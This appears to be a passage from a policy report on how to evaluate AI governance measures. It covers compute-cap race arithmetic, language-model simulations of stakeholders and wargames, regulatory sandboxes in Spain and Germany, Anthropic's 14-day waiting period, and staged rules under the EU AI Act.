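The leader stays in front as long as the rival is delayed at least 43% as much (4.5 / 10.5). A rival might be delayed too if it copies the leader's methods or trains its models on the leader's output. AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped. That would be roughly six months of progress in a year, or half speed, which would put China near the middle row. The group also hopes that China might choose to slow down for its own safety.

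Parrack (2026) is more optimistic in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research group Forethought. Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI computing power as China. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might make the American company's research 1.9 times as fast at the same level of capability. It could therefore slow down to improve safety and later use its extra computing power to regain speed.

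The 15% cap would cancel almost all of this advantage while the cap was in force. It slows research by a factor of about 1.95 in the calculation above, so the American company would work at about the same speed as a Chinese one with equally good models. A looser cap of 30% would slow the American company by a factor of about 1.4 and leave it a third faster than the Chinese one. Parrack also considers what would happen if China pooled its computing power and American companies couldn't, or if export controls failed. Either would reduce the advantage.

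## Using language models to simulate stakeholders and public judgement

Most computer models of AI policy reduce a company or a government to a few numbers. Language models can work from descriptions instead, and evaluators use them in two ways. Some have a model write a short story about a harm and rewrite it as if a policy were in force, then measure how much less serious the harm seems. This lets them compare many policies with little effort. Others try to run a tabletop exercise without human participants, by having models play the companies, agencies and campaigners that a policy affects and predict what each would do and whether it would gain or lose.

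### Rewriting a story as if a law were in force

Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) introduced the rewriting method in *Simulating Policy Impacts* and tried it on Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which sets transparency duties for certain AI systems. They started from 50 kinds of harm that AI might do through the news media, from fake news to lost jobs. For each one, GPT-4 wrote three stories set in the United States in 2029, then rewrote them in light of the text of Article 50. Two of the researchers checked whether the stories showed the intended harm and dropped 11 kinds that GPT-4 couldn't depict reliably.

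That left 117 pairs of stories. The researchers recruited 234 people living in the United States, and six of them rated each pair. The raters scored both versions from 1 to 5 on severity, magnitude (how many people the harm could affect), plausibility and how far the harm fell on vulnerable groups. Half read the original first, and half read the rewritten version first.

Average severity fell from 3.66 to 3.28. The biggest drop was 0.89, for copyright problems, but this figure is less reliable than the others because it comes from only three stories and 18 pairs of ratings. Severity fell by 0.72 for loss of autonomy, 0.63 for harms to workers and 0.56 for political harms. It did not change significantly for harms to education, security and social cohesion.

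These results depend on how GPT-4 depicted the law working. In one story, an AI news generator invents a scandal that drives a politician out of an election. In the rewritten version, the article carries an "AI-generated" label and readers all pay attention to a fact-check. A legislator needs to know whether real readers would do that, but GPT-4 wrote the story as if they would. The ratings are better evidence of which harms people can imagine a label reducing than of whether it would reduce them. A legislator who hoped that Article 50 would reduce polarisation would learn that readers of these stories didn't see it doing so.

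### Searching two billion combinations

In 2026, Barnett and colleagues extended the method to whole packages of policies. The 31 actions against political manipulation, with their two billion or so combinations, came from members of the public. A panel of experts judged nine of the actions legally or technically infeasible. Leaving those out reduces the number of combinations to 2<sup>22</sup>, about 4.2 million, which is still far too many to test one by one. The program gives each package it tries a score,

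*F* = α*M* − β*C* + γ*D*,

where *M* is the fall in perceived harm, *C* is cost and *D* is public support. The evaluator chooses the weights α, β and γ.

To calculate *M*, a model rewrites three stories as if the whole package were law, and OpenAI's o3-mini rates the severity and magnitude of the old and new versions. Each story's score is a weighted sum of the fall in severity (65%) and the fall in magnitude (35%), and *M* is the average score of the three stories. For example, if severity drops from 4.2 to 3.0 and magnitude from 4.0 to 3.2, the story scores 0.65 × 1.2 + 0.35 × 0.8 = 1.06.

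*C* is the sum of the panel's cost ratings, which run from 1 (manageable within existing budgets) to 3 (substantial new funding or a major change in operations). For *D*, members of the public rated each action's priority from 1 to 3 and their agreement with it from 1 to 7. The program multiplies the two averages, so the maximum is 21, and then takes the mean across the package. These are the figures for one package that the program suggested when harm had half the weight:

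| Action | Cost | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Technology companies are open about how they collect and use data | 2 | 19.74 |
| News publishers are open about any use of AI in stories | 1 | 18.90 |
| Schools strengthen digital literacy | 3 | 18.04 |
| News publishers fact-check all stories | 3 | 18.61 |
| Technology companies include sources in their models' answers | 1 | 17.06 |
| Technology companies limit the use of their models in news and politics | 1 | 15.53 |
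| News publishers strengthen the human element in journalism | 2 | 16.05 |
| Technology companies limit the capabilities of AI | 2.25 | 12.80 |
| Whole package | *C* = 15.25 | *D* = 17.09 |

These numbers are on different scales, so before combining them the program converts each to its distance from the average of 1,000 random packages, in standard deviations. Suppose random packages had an average cost of 13 with a standard deviation of 4, and average support of 16 with a standard deviation of 1. This package would be 0.56 standard deviations above average on cost and 1.09 above average on support. With a weight of 0.25 on each, cost would lower the score by 0.14 and support would raise it by 0.27.

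Dropping the last action, "limit the capabilities of AI", would lower the cost to 13 and raise support to 17.70. The program therefore kept it either because the stories seemed less harmful with it or because the search stopped before finding a better package.

The search uses a genetic algorithm, which imitates evolution. For political manipulation, it starts with 201 random packages, scores them and picks pairs, favouring those with high scores. In most pairs, the program swaps part of the two lists of actions to produce two new packages. Each action then has a 3% chance of being added or removed. The program always keeps the three best packages for the next round, and it repeats the process until it stops finding improvements. Because it can settle on a good package and miss a better one, the researchers ran it several times for each harm and each set of weights.

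The weights made a large difference. These averages cover political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism in the news:

| Weight on harm, cost and support | Actions in the package | Fall in severity |
|---|---|---|
| About a third each | 1 | 1.28 |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 5 | 1.58 |
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 3 | 1.67 |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 11 | 1.76 |

A single action achieved almost three-quarters of the reduction that eleven did. A few actions may produce most of the reduction, but o3-mini may also give a lower rating to any story that mentions a new law. The formula also favours short packages when it includes cost and support. Every extra action adds to the total cost, while support is an average, so adding a slightly less popular action lowers it. The equal-weights result is therefore not evidence that one law would be enough.

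### What the score leaves out

The score covers only perceived harm, as rated by o3-mini instead of people. Barnett and colleagues, who call their method a proof of concept, compared o3-mini's severity ratings with those of 109 people across 18 stories. The model's ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with the people's average (1 would be perfect). With only 18 stories, the true correlation could easily be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9. The score also uses the difference between two ratings, which can be less accurate than either rating alone.

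Searching makes such errors worse, because the program picks whichever package o3-mini rates best. If 1,000 packages were equally good and the ratings had random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3, the top package's rating would typically be almost a full point too high. New human ratings of the shortlisted packages would reveal this overestimate.

The paper's four authors served as the cost panel. They have expertise in policy, law, journalism and AI deployment, but they agreed only moderately, and any one of them could exclude an action by calling it infeasible. Labels on AI-generated social media posts were excluded this way, although they had the sixth-highest public support of the 31 actions. The paper recommends that a government use its own panel of policymakers, regulators and other relevant experts.

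Their cost scale also counts only the burden on whoever takes the action. Fact-checking every story has a cost of 3 for publishers, but a government order requiring publishers and technology companies to fact-check has a cost of 1, because the government only has to issue it. A program that minimises cost on this scale will tend to select mandates whose real costs fall on someone else. An evaluator could fix this by rating the total cost to everyone affected.

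### Models in the role of companies and governments

In role-play, simulated companies can respond to a policy and to each other. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested whether this produces accurate predictions. They built PolicyCast, a collection of 1,260 AI policies and 711 published expert analyses. A model receives evidence dated before each decision and predicts whether the policy will pass, whom it will affect and whether each will gain or lose. The researchers compare its predictions with official records, cases they researched themselves and judgements from the expert analyses.

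They score the list of affected groups with F1, a measure that falls when a model names wrong groups or misses affected ones. If a law affects ten groups and a model names eight, five of them correctly, F1 is 2 × 5 / (8 + 10), or 0.56. They also calculate F1 separately for gains and for losses, then average the two. Always giving the more common answer was right 62% of the time but scored only 0.38 on this average.

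Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that the researchers trained further on earlier policies, did best. It scored 0.62 for identifying affected groups and 0.85 for gains and losses, at least 0.17 ahead on both of DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, much larger models that received only instructions and examples. A government might therefore get more from good records of past policies than from a bigger model. But the two larger models were far from the best available in September 2026, and the small model's advantage may come partly from learning how the researchers' labels work. For individual organisations, the extra training raised its score for gains and losses only from 0.61 to 0.69.

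The three models tested predicted gains and losses better when one prompt covered all 34 types of stakeholder than when a separate agent answered for each type, scoring 0.07 to 0.12 higher. Letting the agents read each other's answers and revise their own changed the scores by at most 0.02. Detailed descriptions of the stakeholders' activities and interests didn't help either, and lowered DeepSeek-V3's score from 0.61 to 0.45. Showing the models 16 earlier policies with known effects usually helped.

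Twenty rounds of conversation produced no consistent improvement. In debates, the agents changed only 4% of their answers. In simulated talks about American export controls on chips, no agent changed its position, even where, according to the written summary, some had.

The agents did change their actions, though. To find out why, Le and colleagues took 121 cases in which an agent had accepted another's proposal, restarted the agent from the same point and varied what it read.

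| What the agent read | Agents that took the action |
|---|---|
| No proposal | 5.8% |
| The other agent's full pitch | 35.5% |
| The action named as one available option | 40.5% |

The difference between the last two rows is small enough to be chance, so the pitch had no detectable effect beyond that of mentioning the option. This is a serious problem for anyone using agents to look for loopholes. Many simulated companies will get round a waiting period by lending their new model to a start-up if the prompt tells them they could, but few may think of it otherwise. Neither count is an estimate of how many real companies would use the loophole.

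Instructions to agents can also affect which alliances form. In one simulation of export controls, none of 77 coalitions included both American and Chinese actors. After the researchers told agents to include a partner from the opposing bloc, 37 of 72 coalitions did. In another simulation, Nvidia and Microsoft proposed a partnership to supply computing power for a federal research programme, whereas the real companies contributed separately.

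A high score on PolicyCast can mean that a model agrees with commentators, because many of the reference answers on gains and losses come from analysts' opinions, and a language model extracted some of them. The dates also protect less against hindsight than they appear to, because many of the prior events come from analyses published after the bill, whose writers may have known which events turned out to matter, and some models had already learned of later outcomes in training. Among 99 bills, checking only whether a bill was an American federal one predicted its fate better than a model that read the text. The model did slightly better than this check when it was also given prior events.

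### Wargames between models

Framing matters just as much in military games. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players act for two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, in a border crisis. The players avoided war, and avoided it again after Red received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When the designers then told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

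Earlier work had suggested that models normally escalate. Stanford HAI reported that all five models in one simulation escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and Kenneth Payne found that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of games. League and Dawson set no goals in their peaceful games and let players describe any move, while Payne's players chose from a menu. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they can't tell which difference mattered. The menu is a plausible cause, because in the PolicyCast results naming an option was enough to make agents take it.

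*Human vs. Machine* compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to its choices. An evaluator who uses a model to simulate how a cautious company and a reckless one would respond to the same rule can't assume that describing them differently in the prompt will make them behave differently.

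Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie go further in War on the Rocks, calling it a "category error" to treat games played only by models as wargames. They see wargames as a way to study how people think, so a game without people can reveal only how models behave. They are right about most questions in AI governance, but model behaviour is the right thing to study if companies or governments let AI agents make the decisions.

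Games that mix human players with language models avoid part of the problem. In its Arctic wargame, the National Security Institute had human defence attachés from NATO countries play against an AI-run Russia, which followed a weighted model of Russian priorities and limits on escalation. In a game testing a waiting period, a language model could play the foreign rival, and people with experience of AI companies could play the developer, since the game is meant to show how a developer would evade the rule.

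### Is a believable simulation good enough?

A review by Larooij and Törnberg, which Le and colleagues cite, found that 15 of 35 studies using generative agents validated their results only by judging whether they seemed plausible. Language models are good at writing plausible text, so this test is too easy to pass. An earlier version of the review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), argues that language models may make simulations harder to validate, because nobody can inspect an agent's reasoning the way they can inspect a simple written rule.

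Simulated people also tend to be too alike. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which uses language models to play its actors, cites earlier criticism that such agents drift towards an "average persona". *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) simulated how Canadian adults with different skills would judge their country's AI strategy. It warns that the differences it found between groups may partly reflect the model's assumptions about labels such as "has never used a digital device", and that the simulation can't replace consulting Indigenous communities, displaced workers or people without digital access. Officials will be most tempted to simulate these groups because they are the hardest to survey.

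Defenders of these tools mostly recommend them for less ambitious uses than prediction. Barnett and colleagues, for instance, offer theirs only for early screening. Chen (2026), in *Human-Simulation Interaction*, argues that officials should use simulations to explore possibilities, and that better accuracy alone won't make simulations trustworthy for policy. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025), a study with emergency planners, presents simulations as an addition to existing tools.

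This defence justifies using a screen to find options, but not to reject them. Suppose four of the possible policies are good and a screen has a 70% chance of keeping each one. It has a 99% chance of keeping at least one, but only a 24% chance of keeping all four. An official can reasonably use such a screen to draw up a shortlist, as long as nobody later cites it as the reason for dropping a policy.

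Even for exploration, a simulation should improve on asking a model directly. *Augur* (2026), which simulates reactions to product and policy changes, tested this against a standard for success set in advance. Four models answered questions about decisions, first from each decision's title alone and then with a simulation to read. Overall, the simulation missed the standard. GPT-5.2 improved from 46% correct to 66%, but Claude Opus fell 4 points from 84%. Anyone using a strong model should therefore check that the simulation improves its answers before paying for it.

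### Checks to ask for

Anyone asked to rely on a simulation can request a safety case, a structured argument that the tool is good enough for a stated use, with evidence that outsiders can audit. The safety case should begin by stating exactly what is being claimed. *What People Almost Did* (2026) distinguishes claims about what people do from claims about why they do it. A simulation may correctly predict how many companies will file reports late but be wrong about why, which a legislator needs to know to change their behaviour. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) adds that the audit should be stricter when the stakes are higher and when the simulated agents have more freedom. A tool that suggests loopholes to a drafter needs less evidence than one that estimates how many companies will comply.

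The developers should then test the tool on real decisions made after the model's training data ends, and compare its results with those of a simple rule and a single direct prompt. If the simple rule does as well, the simulation isn't needed.

Simulations with language models, like tabletop exercises, should compare otherwise identical runs with and without the measure. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) does this for companies deciding whether to adopt AI, using the same fixed model version and prompts with and without insurance. Its log covers 262,563 decision points, but they come from only six runs, and agents within a run negotiate with each other, so their decisions aren't independent. The effective sample size for judging insurance is therefore much closer to six.

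The developers should then test whether the result is robust. They can reword the prompts, reorder the options, switch to a model from another company, and remove any mention of the response they are looking for. They can also add a placebo, a measure that should have no effect, such as a law on the type of paper newspapers are printed on. If perceived political manipulation falls by 0.5 points under the placebo, a fall of 0.6 under a real measure is almost no evidence that the measure works.

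People should check the simulated answers that matter most. Defense One (2025) similarly argues that using AI in wargames is safer on familiar topics because experts can cross-check the results. For a waiting period, an evaluator could mix simulated evasions with some that companies have used, show them to compliance lawyers and former AI researchers without saying which came from a model, and ask which ones they would expect to see.

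## Pilots, sandboxes and other trials

Only a trial shows what happens when real organisations try to follow a rule, though experts can judge whether a simulated company's behaviour is plausible. In policy prototyping, firms work through a draft rule and report where it is unclear or impractical. In a regulatory sandbox, officials supervise firms that are developing or testing a product, sometimes with certain rules relaxed. Officials can also rehearse a procedure with a few firms before launching it. Finally, a company can adopt a measure before any law requires it.

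| Form | Case | Participants | Length | What it can test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy prototyping | Open Loop's test of the draft EU AI Act | 53 organisations | Three weeks in 2022 | Whether firms understand the wording and think they can comply |
| Regulatory sandbox | Spain's sandbox for high-risk AI | 12 AI systems, of which 11 finished | April 2025 to June 2026 | What firms have to do to comply |
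| Rehearsed procedure | Germany's simulation of an AI sandbox | 2 medical device companies | Seven months from May 2025 | Whether officials can run the procedure |
| Voluntary adoption | Anthropic's waiting period | One company | 14 days for each new frontier model | Whether researchers can work under the rule, and what it costs them |

### Trying out a draft law

Open Loop is a policy-testing programme supported by Meta. In June and July 2022, 62 people from 53 organisations answered its questions about parts of the draft AI Act and applied those provisions to invented cases. Estonian ministries and Malta's digital regulator were partners. Andrade and Zarra (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Act*, report that most participants found the provisions clear and feasible.

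The detailed answers, however, revealed a problem with the draft's definitions. Participants generally understood that a "provider" develops an AI system and a "user" puts one to use, but 45% of the 48 who answered disagreed that the two are always distinct in practice. In one invented case, an online retailer hires a consultancy to build a model for selecting job candidates, a marketing company supplies the training data, and the model turns out to be biased against women. Participants disagreed about which of the three companies was liable. Asking only whether the definitions were clear would have missed this problem.

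Participants also thought it unrealistic to require "complete" and "error-free" data, and preferred a European Parliament amendment that asked for best efforts. The final Act requires such data only "to the best extent possible". Parliament had already proposed the change, so the trial probably didn't cause it, but the trial did give legislators some evidence for it.

Participants did not have to make a product comply with the draft, so the results on feasibility are mostly opinions. Andrade and Zarra warn that participants may have misjudged their own ability to comply. An earlier trial, in autumn 2020, combined a prototype law on AI risk assessments with a playbook for carrying them out. Open Loop reported that the combination helped companies identify risks they might otherwise have left unaddressed.

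The organiser also had an interest in the result. *Testing the EU’s AI Act’s Effectiveness With the Open Loop Initiative* (2023), the researchers' summary for Meta, shows that both worked on AI policy at the company. In the hiring case, the consultancy trains its model with an open-source framework from "a social technology company". Meta created one such framework, PyTorch. Few participants thought the framework's supplier should be liable. They may be right, but a neutral organiser should have written the question.

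### Supervised testing in Spain and a rehearsal in Germany

Spain opened its sandbox before the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems applied. *Spain*, a profile by the Italian university LUMSA, reports that more than 300 people attended an information session in January 2025. The government received 44 applications, and AESIA (2025), the Spanish AI supervisor, reports that the teams behind twelve high-risk systems received training and advice. The teams learned what the Act required, analysed and adapted their systems, and then went through a compliance check. Eleven systems had completed the programme by June 2026, as Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service announced in *Government successfully concludes Europe’s first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026).

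The main result for everyone else is a set of 16 non-binding guides. According to the OECD, they consist of two introductions, a series of technical guides to particular requirements, and a checklist manual. AESIA's *Resources for using AI* says the guides will also give the European Commission's working group a basis for EU-wide guidelines. A dozen Spanish projects may therefore influence how companies across Europe interpret the Act.

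The ministry's closing statement presents the sandbox as proof that a country can innovate while it regulates, but it gives no figures for the cost of compliance and doesn't explain what happened to the twelfth system. The sandbox shows that eleven teams could complete the process with help from public advisers. Most companies will have only the guides, so a good next test would be to give the guides to firms outside the sandbox and see how far they get without advisers.

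German authorities started with a rehearsal, in which the Bundesnetzagentur, a federal regulator, worked with the federal data protection commissioner and the digital ministry of the state of Hesse. Two medical device companies took part for about five months. Neither had test data that met the legal requirements, so the officials did no technical testing and concentrated on how the AI Act overlaps with the EU's rules on medical devices and data protection.

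Discovering the missing data at this stage was useful, because the problem delayed two projects instead of disrupting a national programme. Bundesnetzagentur's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Pilot Project* (2026) recommends checking for suitable data before accepting a project. It also advises officials to settle confidentiality in advance and to make clear that they don't act as a company's lawyers, since companies often expect more than guidance. The report leaves open how lessons should reach legislators, who often work at a higher level of government than the authorities that supervise the market.

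### Anthropic's 14-day waiting period

When Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, Anthropic adopted a 14-day period "as an experiment". After training each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", the company will not use it during that period for research aimed at making future models more capable, according to the commitment quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

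Häggström calls the offer inadequate. Even if six more generations of models separate today's AI from one that nobody can stop, and all progress halts during each 14-day wait, the gain is only 84 days. Estimates from computer models range from two weeks to 37 days, which is Gould and Bostock's estimate for superintelligence. This criticism is convincing if the wait is meant as protection, but the wait could still be valuable as a trial, and Lifland welcomes it partly as practice. The trial's value to other companies and to legislators depends on what Anthropic records.

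| What to record | Why others need it |
|---|---|
| Date of the last change to the model's weights, and date of its first use in capabilities research | Shows how long the wait really lasted |
| Every new model, including those judged not to advance the frontier | Shows whether the company applied the rule selectively |
| All uses of the model during the wait, with their purpose | Reveals capabilities research under another name |
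| Research speed before, during and after the wait | Gives a first estimate of the delay |
| Work postponed until day 15 | Shows how much of the delay staff later made up |
| Faults found during the wait, and what staff did about them | Shows whether the extra time improved safety |
| Exceptions and breaches | Tells drafters which exemptions a law would need |

Comparing researchers' output during and after the delay can overstate how much work they lost, because they may use the wait to prepare later experiments. Suppose they complete 100 experiments a fortnight with the old model and could complete 130 with the new one. They complete 100 during a two-week wait and 140 in the following fortnight, including ten extra experiments they prepared while waiting. Comparing the two fortnights suggests that they lost 40 experiments. But without the wait they would have completed 260 in four weeks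 instead of 240, so they lost 20, or about two days' work at the new speed.

Nobody can observe the 130 experiments that researchers would have completed during the wait. Anthropic could estimate their number without breaking its commitment by randomly choosing some research teams to receive the new model on day 15 and giving it to the rest on day 29. Comparing how many experiments the two groups completed in those two weeks would show how much the new model speeds up research, as long as the teams with early access didn't share its results with the others.

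Outsiders could check the records. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that METR, SecureBio and Accenture have evaluators inside Anthropic with "employee-like access". ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR used internal data and staff interviews to estimate Anthropic's pace. That estimate provides a baseline from before the delay.

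*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) provides another by publishing the company's record of pretraining loss. Loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and lower is better. This record would not show any improvement from the second stage, in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants.

Amodei describes the company's voluntary steps as a demonstration of its belief in the principles behind them, which means they are meant to persuade people. To serve as an experiment, they must also be able to fail, so Anthropic should announce in advance which results would lead it to lengthen, shorten or drop the wait. Even a good record would be weak evidence about a wait of 60 to 90 days, because staff may be able to fill two weeks with other work but not three months. It also wouldn't show how a company that opposed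 the rule would behave.

### Choosing participants, comparisons and what to publish

Volunteers for a trial usually differ from the firms the law would apply to. Most of Open Loop's participants joined by personal invitation, and only four of the 53 organisations had more than 250 employees. At least five sold tools for governing AI, two were law firms and one was a university. Organisations like these may find a legal text easier to follow than an ordinary software company would. Sellers of governance tools can also profit from regulation.

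Relying on volunteers can distort a trial's estimate of costs. Suppose 20% of the firms a law covers are well prepared and would spend €10,000 each on compliance, while the others would spend €40,000 each. The true average is €34,000. If eight of ten volunteers are well prepared, the trial's average is only €16,000. An evaluator who knows the true proportions can correct this by giving the unprepared volunteers more weight. But if none of the firms that would try to evade the law volunteered, weighting can't correct for their absence.

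A sandbox can also have the opposite bias. The Bundesnetzagentur recommends accepting only companies with a fundamental legal question that they couldn't resolve by consulting a lawyer. This is a good way to find where the law is unclear, but these companies' costs will probably be higher than average.

Evaluators must next choose what to compare. They can test which of two draft wordings is clearer by randomly giving each firm one of them and asking all the firms to classify the same products. Officials can test whether a sandbox helps by holding a lottery for places among the suitable applicants. AESIA could try this in the further calls for applications it plans. Suppose 24 applicants are suitable, 12 get places, and all 24 later take the same compliance check. If nine of the participants pass and four of the other applicants do, the sandbox probably helped. If it had made no difference,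 there would be only a 5% chance of the lottery producing a gap at least that large in its favour.

Publishing what companies say in a trial makes it more open but can make them less frank. Open Loop printed many comments under the companies' names, which lets readers take the source into account, but few companies would describe in public how they might get round a rule. The Bundesnetzagentur suggests that a company's exit report, the official summary of its time in the sandbox, should include a version fit for publication, with the full report published only if the company agrees. If mainly successful companies agree, the public record will look too favourable. Regulators could prevent this by requiring every participant to provide a few anonymous figures, including the hours spent on each duty and the reason for leaving early.

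### Why trials reveal little about rare harms

A small trial can quickly find unclear wording, just as a few exercises can reveal a loophole. Costs are also easy to study, because every participant has them. For example, a trial could test the assumption, used in the AI Act's cost estimate, that informing users takes 113 hours per system. If eleven teams logged their hours and the standard deviation was 60% of the average, the 95% margin of error would be about 40% of the average either way, which is small enough to show if the assumption was wrong by a factor of two.

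Serious harms are too rare for this. Suppose twelve firms take part for five months, which makes 60 firm-months, and nothing goes wrong. To find the highest monthly risk *p* that is still reasonably consistent with this record, an evaluator can look for the value that gives a 5% chance of no incidents:

(1 − *p*)<sup>60</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/60</sup> ≈ 4.9%.

This is the 95% upper bound. Dividing three by the number of firm-months gives almost the same answer whenever that number is fairly large.

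| Firm-months without an incident | Upper bound on monthly risk | Chance of an incident within a year at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 97% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 45% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1% |

After 60 firm-months without an incident, each firm's chance of having one within a year could therefore still be 45%. Two firms for five months, as in Germany, would provide only 10 firm-months, and those would count only if the firms' systems were in real use. The calculation also assumes that someone would notice any incident and that the firms' risks are independent. If all twelve firms built their products on the same AI model, one fault could affect them all, and the true bound would be higher.

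A clean record is even weaker evidence of whether the rule worked. If each firm's risk of an incident is 1% a month without the rule, there is a 55% chance of no incidents in 60 firm-months without it. If the rule halves the risk, the chance rises to 74%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, a trial would need about 4,700 firm-months with the rule and as many without it, or nearly 800 firms in total for a year.

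Evaluators can learn more by testing the steps that are supposed to prevent harm. For example, they could plant 50 errors in an AI system's output and count how many the human overseers catch. If overseers catch 40 following the draft rule and 25 without it, the improvement is 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12 to 48. Anthropic could also have one team hide faults in test models and count how many another team finds in 14, 30 and 60 days. This would show whether a longer wait gives safety researchers an advantage, though planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

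### Do sandboxes favour participants or weaken the rules?

Participants in a sandbox get months of official attention that their competitors don't. The Bundesnetzagentur's report says that authorities can count participation in a company's favour when they assess the finished product, which may speed up its certification. In response to the charge of favouritism, it says officials should choose cases of wide interest and publish what they learn, so that other companies benefit too. But it leaves market distortion as an open question, partly because the most useful lessons may depend on a participant's trade secrets. A lottery would make access fairer, although the winners would still have a head start.

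Critics also say that sandboxes weaken the rules. Some laws let officials suspend legal requirements during an experiment, and Open Loop's recommendations listed protection from enforcement as a condition for an effective sandbox. Under the AI Act, authorities may not fine participants for breaching the Act if they keep to the agreed plan and follow official guidance in good faith. Defenders can reply that participants remain liable for damage to other people, and that officials can suspend testing if they can't reduce a significant risk. Spain's AI bill would also require authorities responsible for fundamental rights to take part in every sandbox.

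These safeguards address much of the legal objection, but officials who have spent a year helping a company may still be reluctant to find fault with its product. Regulators can reduce this problem by having different staff do the final assessment. Suspending fines also limits what a sandbox can show about enforcement, because a company may admit mistakes that it would hide if it could be fined.

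## Introducing a measure in stages and revising it

Introducing a rule in stages lets legislators see how companies behave once it binds all of them, which a trial with volunteers can't show. They can use what they learn at each stage to decide on the next. Legislators usually stage a rule to give companies time to prepare, but staging is also a way to evaluate the rule if officials decide beforehand what they want to learn from each stage.

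Suppose a cap on the share of computing power that companies use for research starts with six months of reporting only, is set at 40% for the next six months, and then falls to 20%. Before the 40% stage, officials could write down three questions: whether audited research shares fall to 40%, whether capability gains slow by at least a quarter, and whether companies move more than 5% of their computing power abroad. They would also write down how they would respond to each answer, for instance by postponing the 20% stage if companies move more than 5% abroad.

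Officials can learn more from a measure if companies start following it at different times. If every company starts on the same day, officials can only compare the months before with the months after, when much else in AI will have changed. If two of five companies start six months early, officials can compare them with the other three during those months, though the comparison is weak and the first two will object to starting early.

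### Clauses that let a rule change

A phased start brings different duties into force on different dates. A review clause requires officials to examine a rule by a set date, but the rule stays as it is unless somebody acts on the findings. A sunset clause ends the rule on a set date unless legislators renew it.

Drafters can also let an agency update a number in a law without new legislation. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission change the training compute threshold for general-purpose models with systemic risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, normally gives the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, three months to object to a change, and they can take three more. The Commission's power lasts five years and then renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

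A trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that tightens, loosens or reopens a measure when an indicator meets it. A usable trigger specifies the indicator, its value, the data source, who decides, how fast, and what happens if nobody acts. "The cap will tighten if AI progress becomes dangerously fast" is too vague. A more specific trigger could lower a cap from 40% to 20% if auditors' tests show that the leading company's best internal model has gained more than 10 points on a capability index within six months. The regulator would have 14 days to confirm or reject the result, and if it did neither, the cap would fall on day 15.

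The default matters because officials may be slow or under pressure. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof suggests either automatic circuit-breakers or a schedule for tightening or loosening restrictions that applies unless someone overrides it. But an automatic rule can't detect a faulty measurement, so the regulator should be able to cancel a change if it publishes its reasons.

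### The AI Act's timetable

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start in steps. These are the main dates after the 2026 amendment, which ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* includes:

| Start | Duties | Original start |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First bans, and AI training for staff | Unchanged |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, and most rules on supervision and penalties | Unchanged |
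| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency | Unchanged |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that make intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None, as the ban is new |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 |

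The original dates depended on technical standards, official guidance and national authorities being ready in time. Standards turn a general duty, such as making a system accurate, into specifications that a company can test its product against. The standards were late. Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the committee writing them indicated the full set might not be available before December 2026. Governments were also slow to appoint the authorities that would supervise the rules. No company had yet had to follow the high-risk duties, so the duties themselves hadn't failed.

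In November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed to solve this by tying the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other support. Duties for listed uses would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that such support was available, and duties for products after 12 months (Niestadt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). If the Commission never confirmed this, the duties would have started on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

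Legislators kept those last two dates and dropped the trigger, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes. This gave companies certainty but ruled out an earlier start. If the Commission had confirmed on 1 January 2027 that support was available, the proposal would have started the duties for listed uses on 1 July, five months before the date now in the law.

The new dates still rest on the assumption that standards and guidance will be ready in time. The amending regulation urges the Commission to have them ready, but it doesn't specify what happens if they are late again.

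Part of the delay's effect is also permanent. If a company puts a type of high-risk system on the market before the duties start, it can keep selling that type without complying until it significantly changes the design. If companies launched 50 new types a month for the listed uses, a 16-month delay would exempt another 800 types, some of which might stay on sale for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

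The amendment didn't change the Act's review dates. According to the European Commission's *Article 112*, an online copy of the review clause, the Commission must check the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices every year. By 2 August 2028 it must report on whether the high-risk list needs new areas and whether supervision works. It must review the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that.

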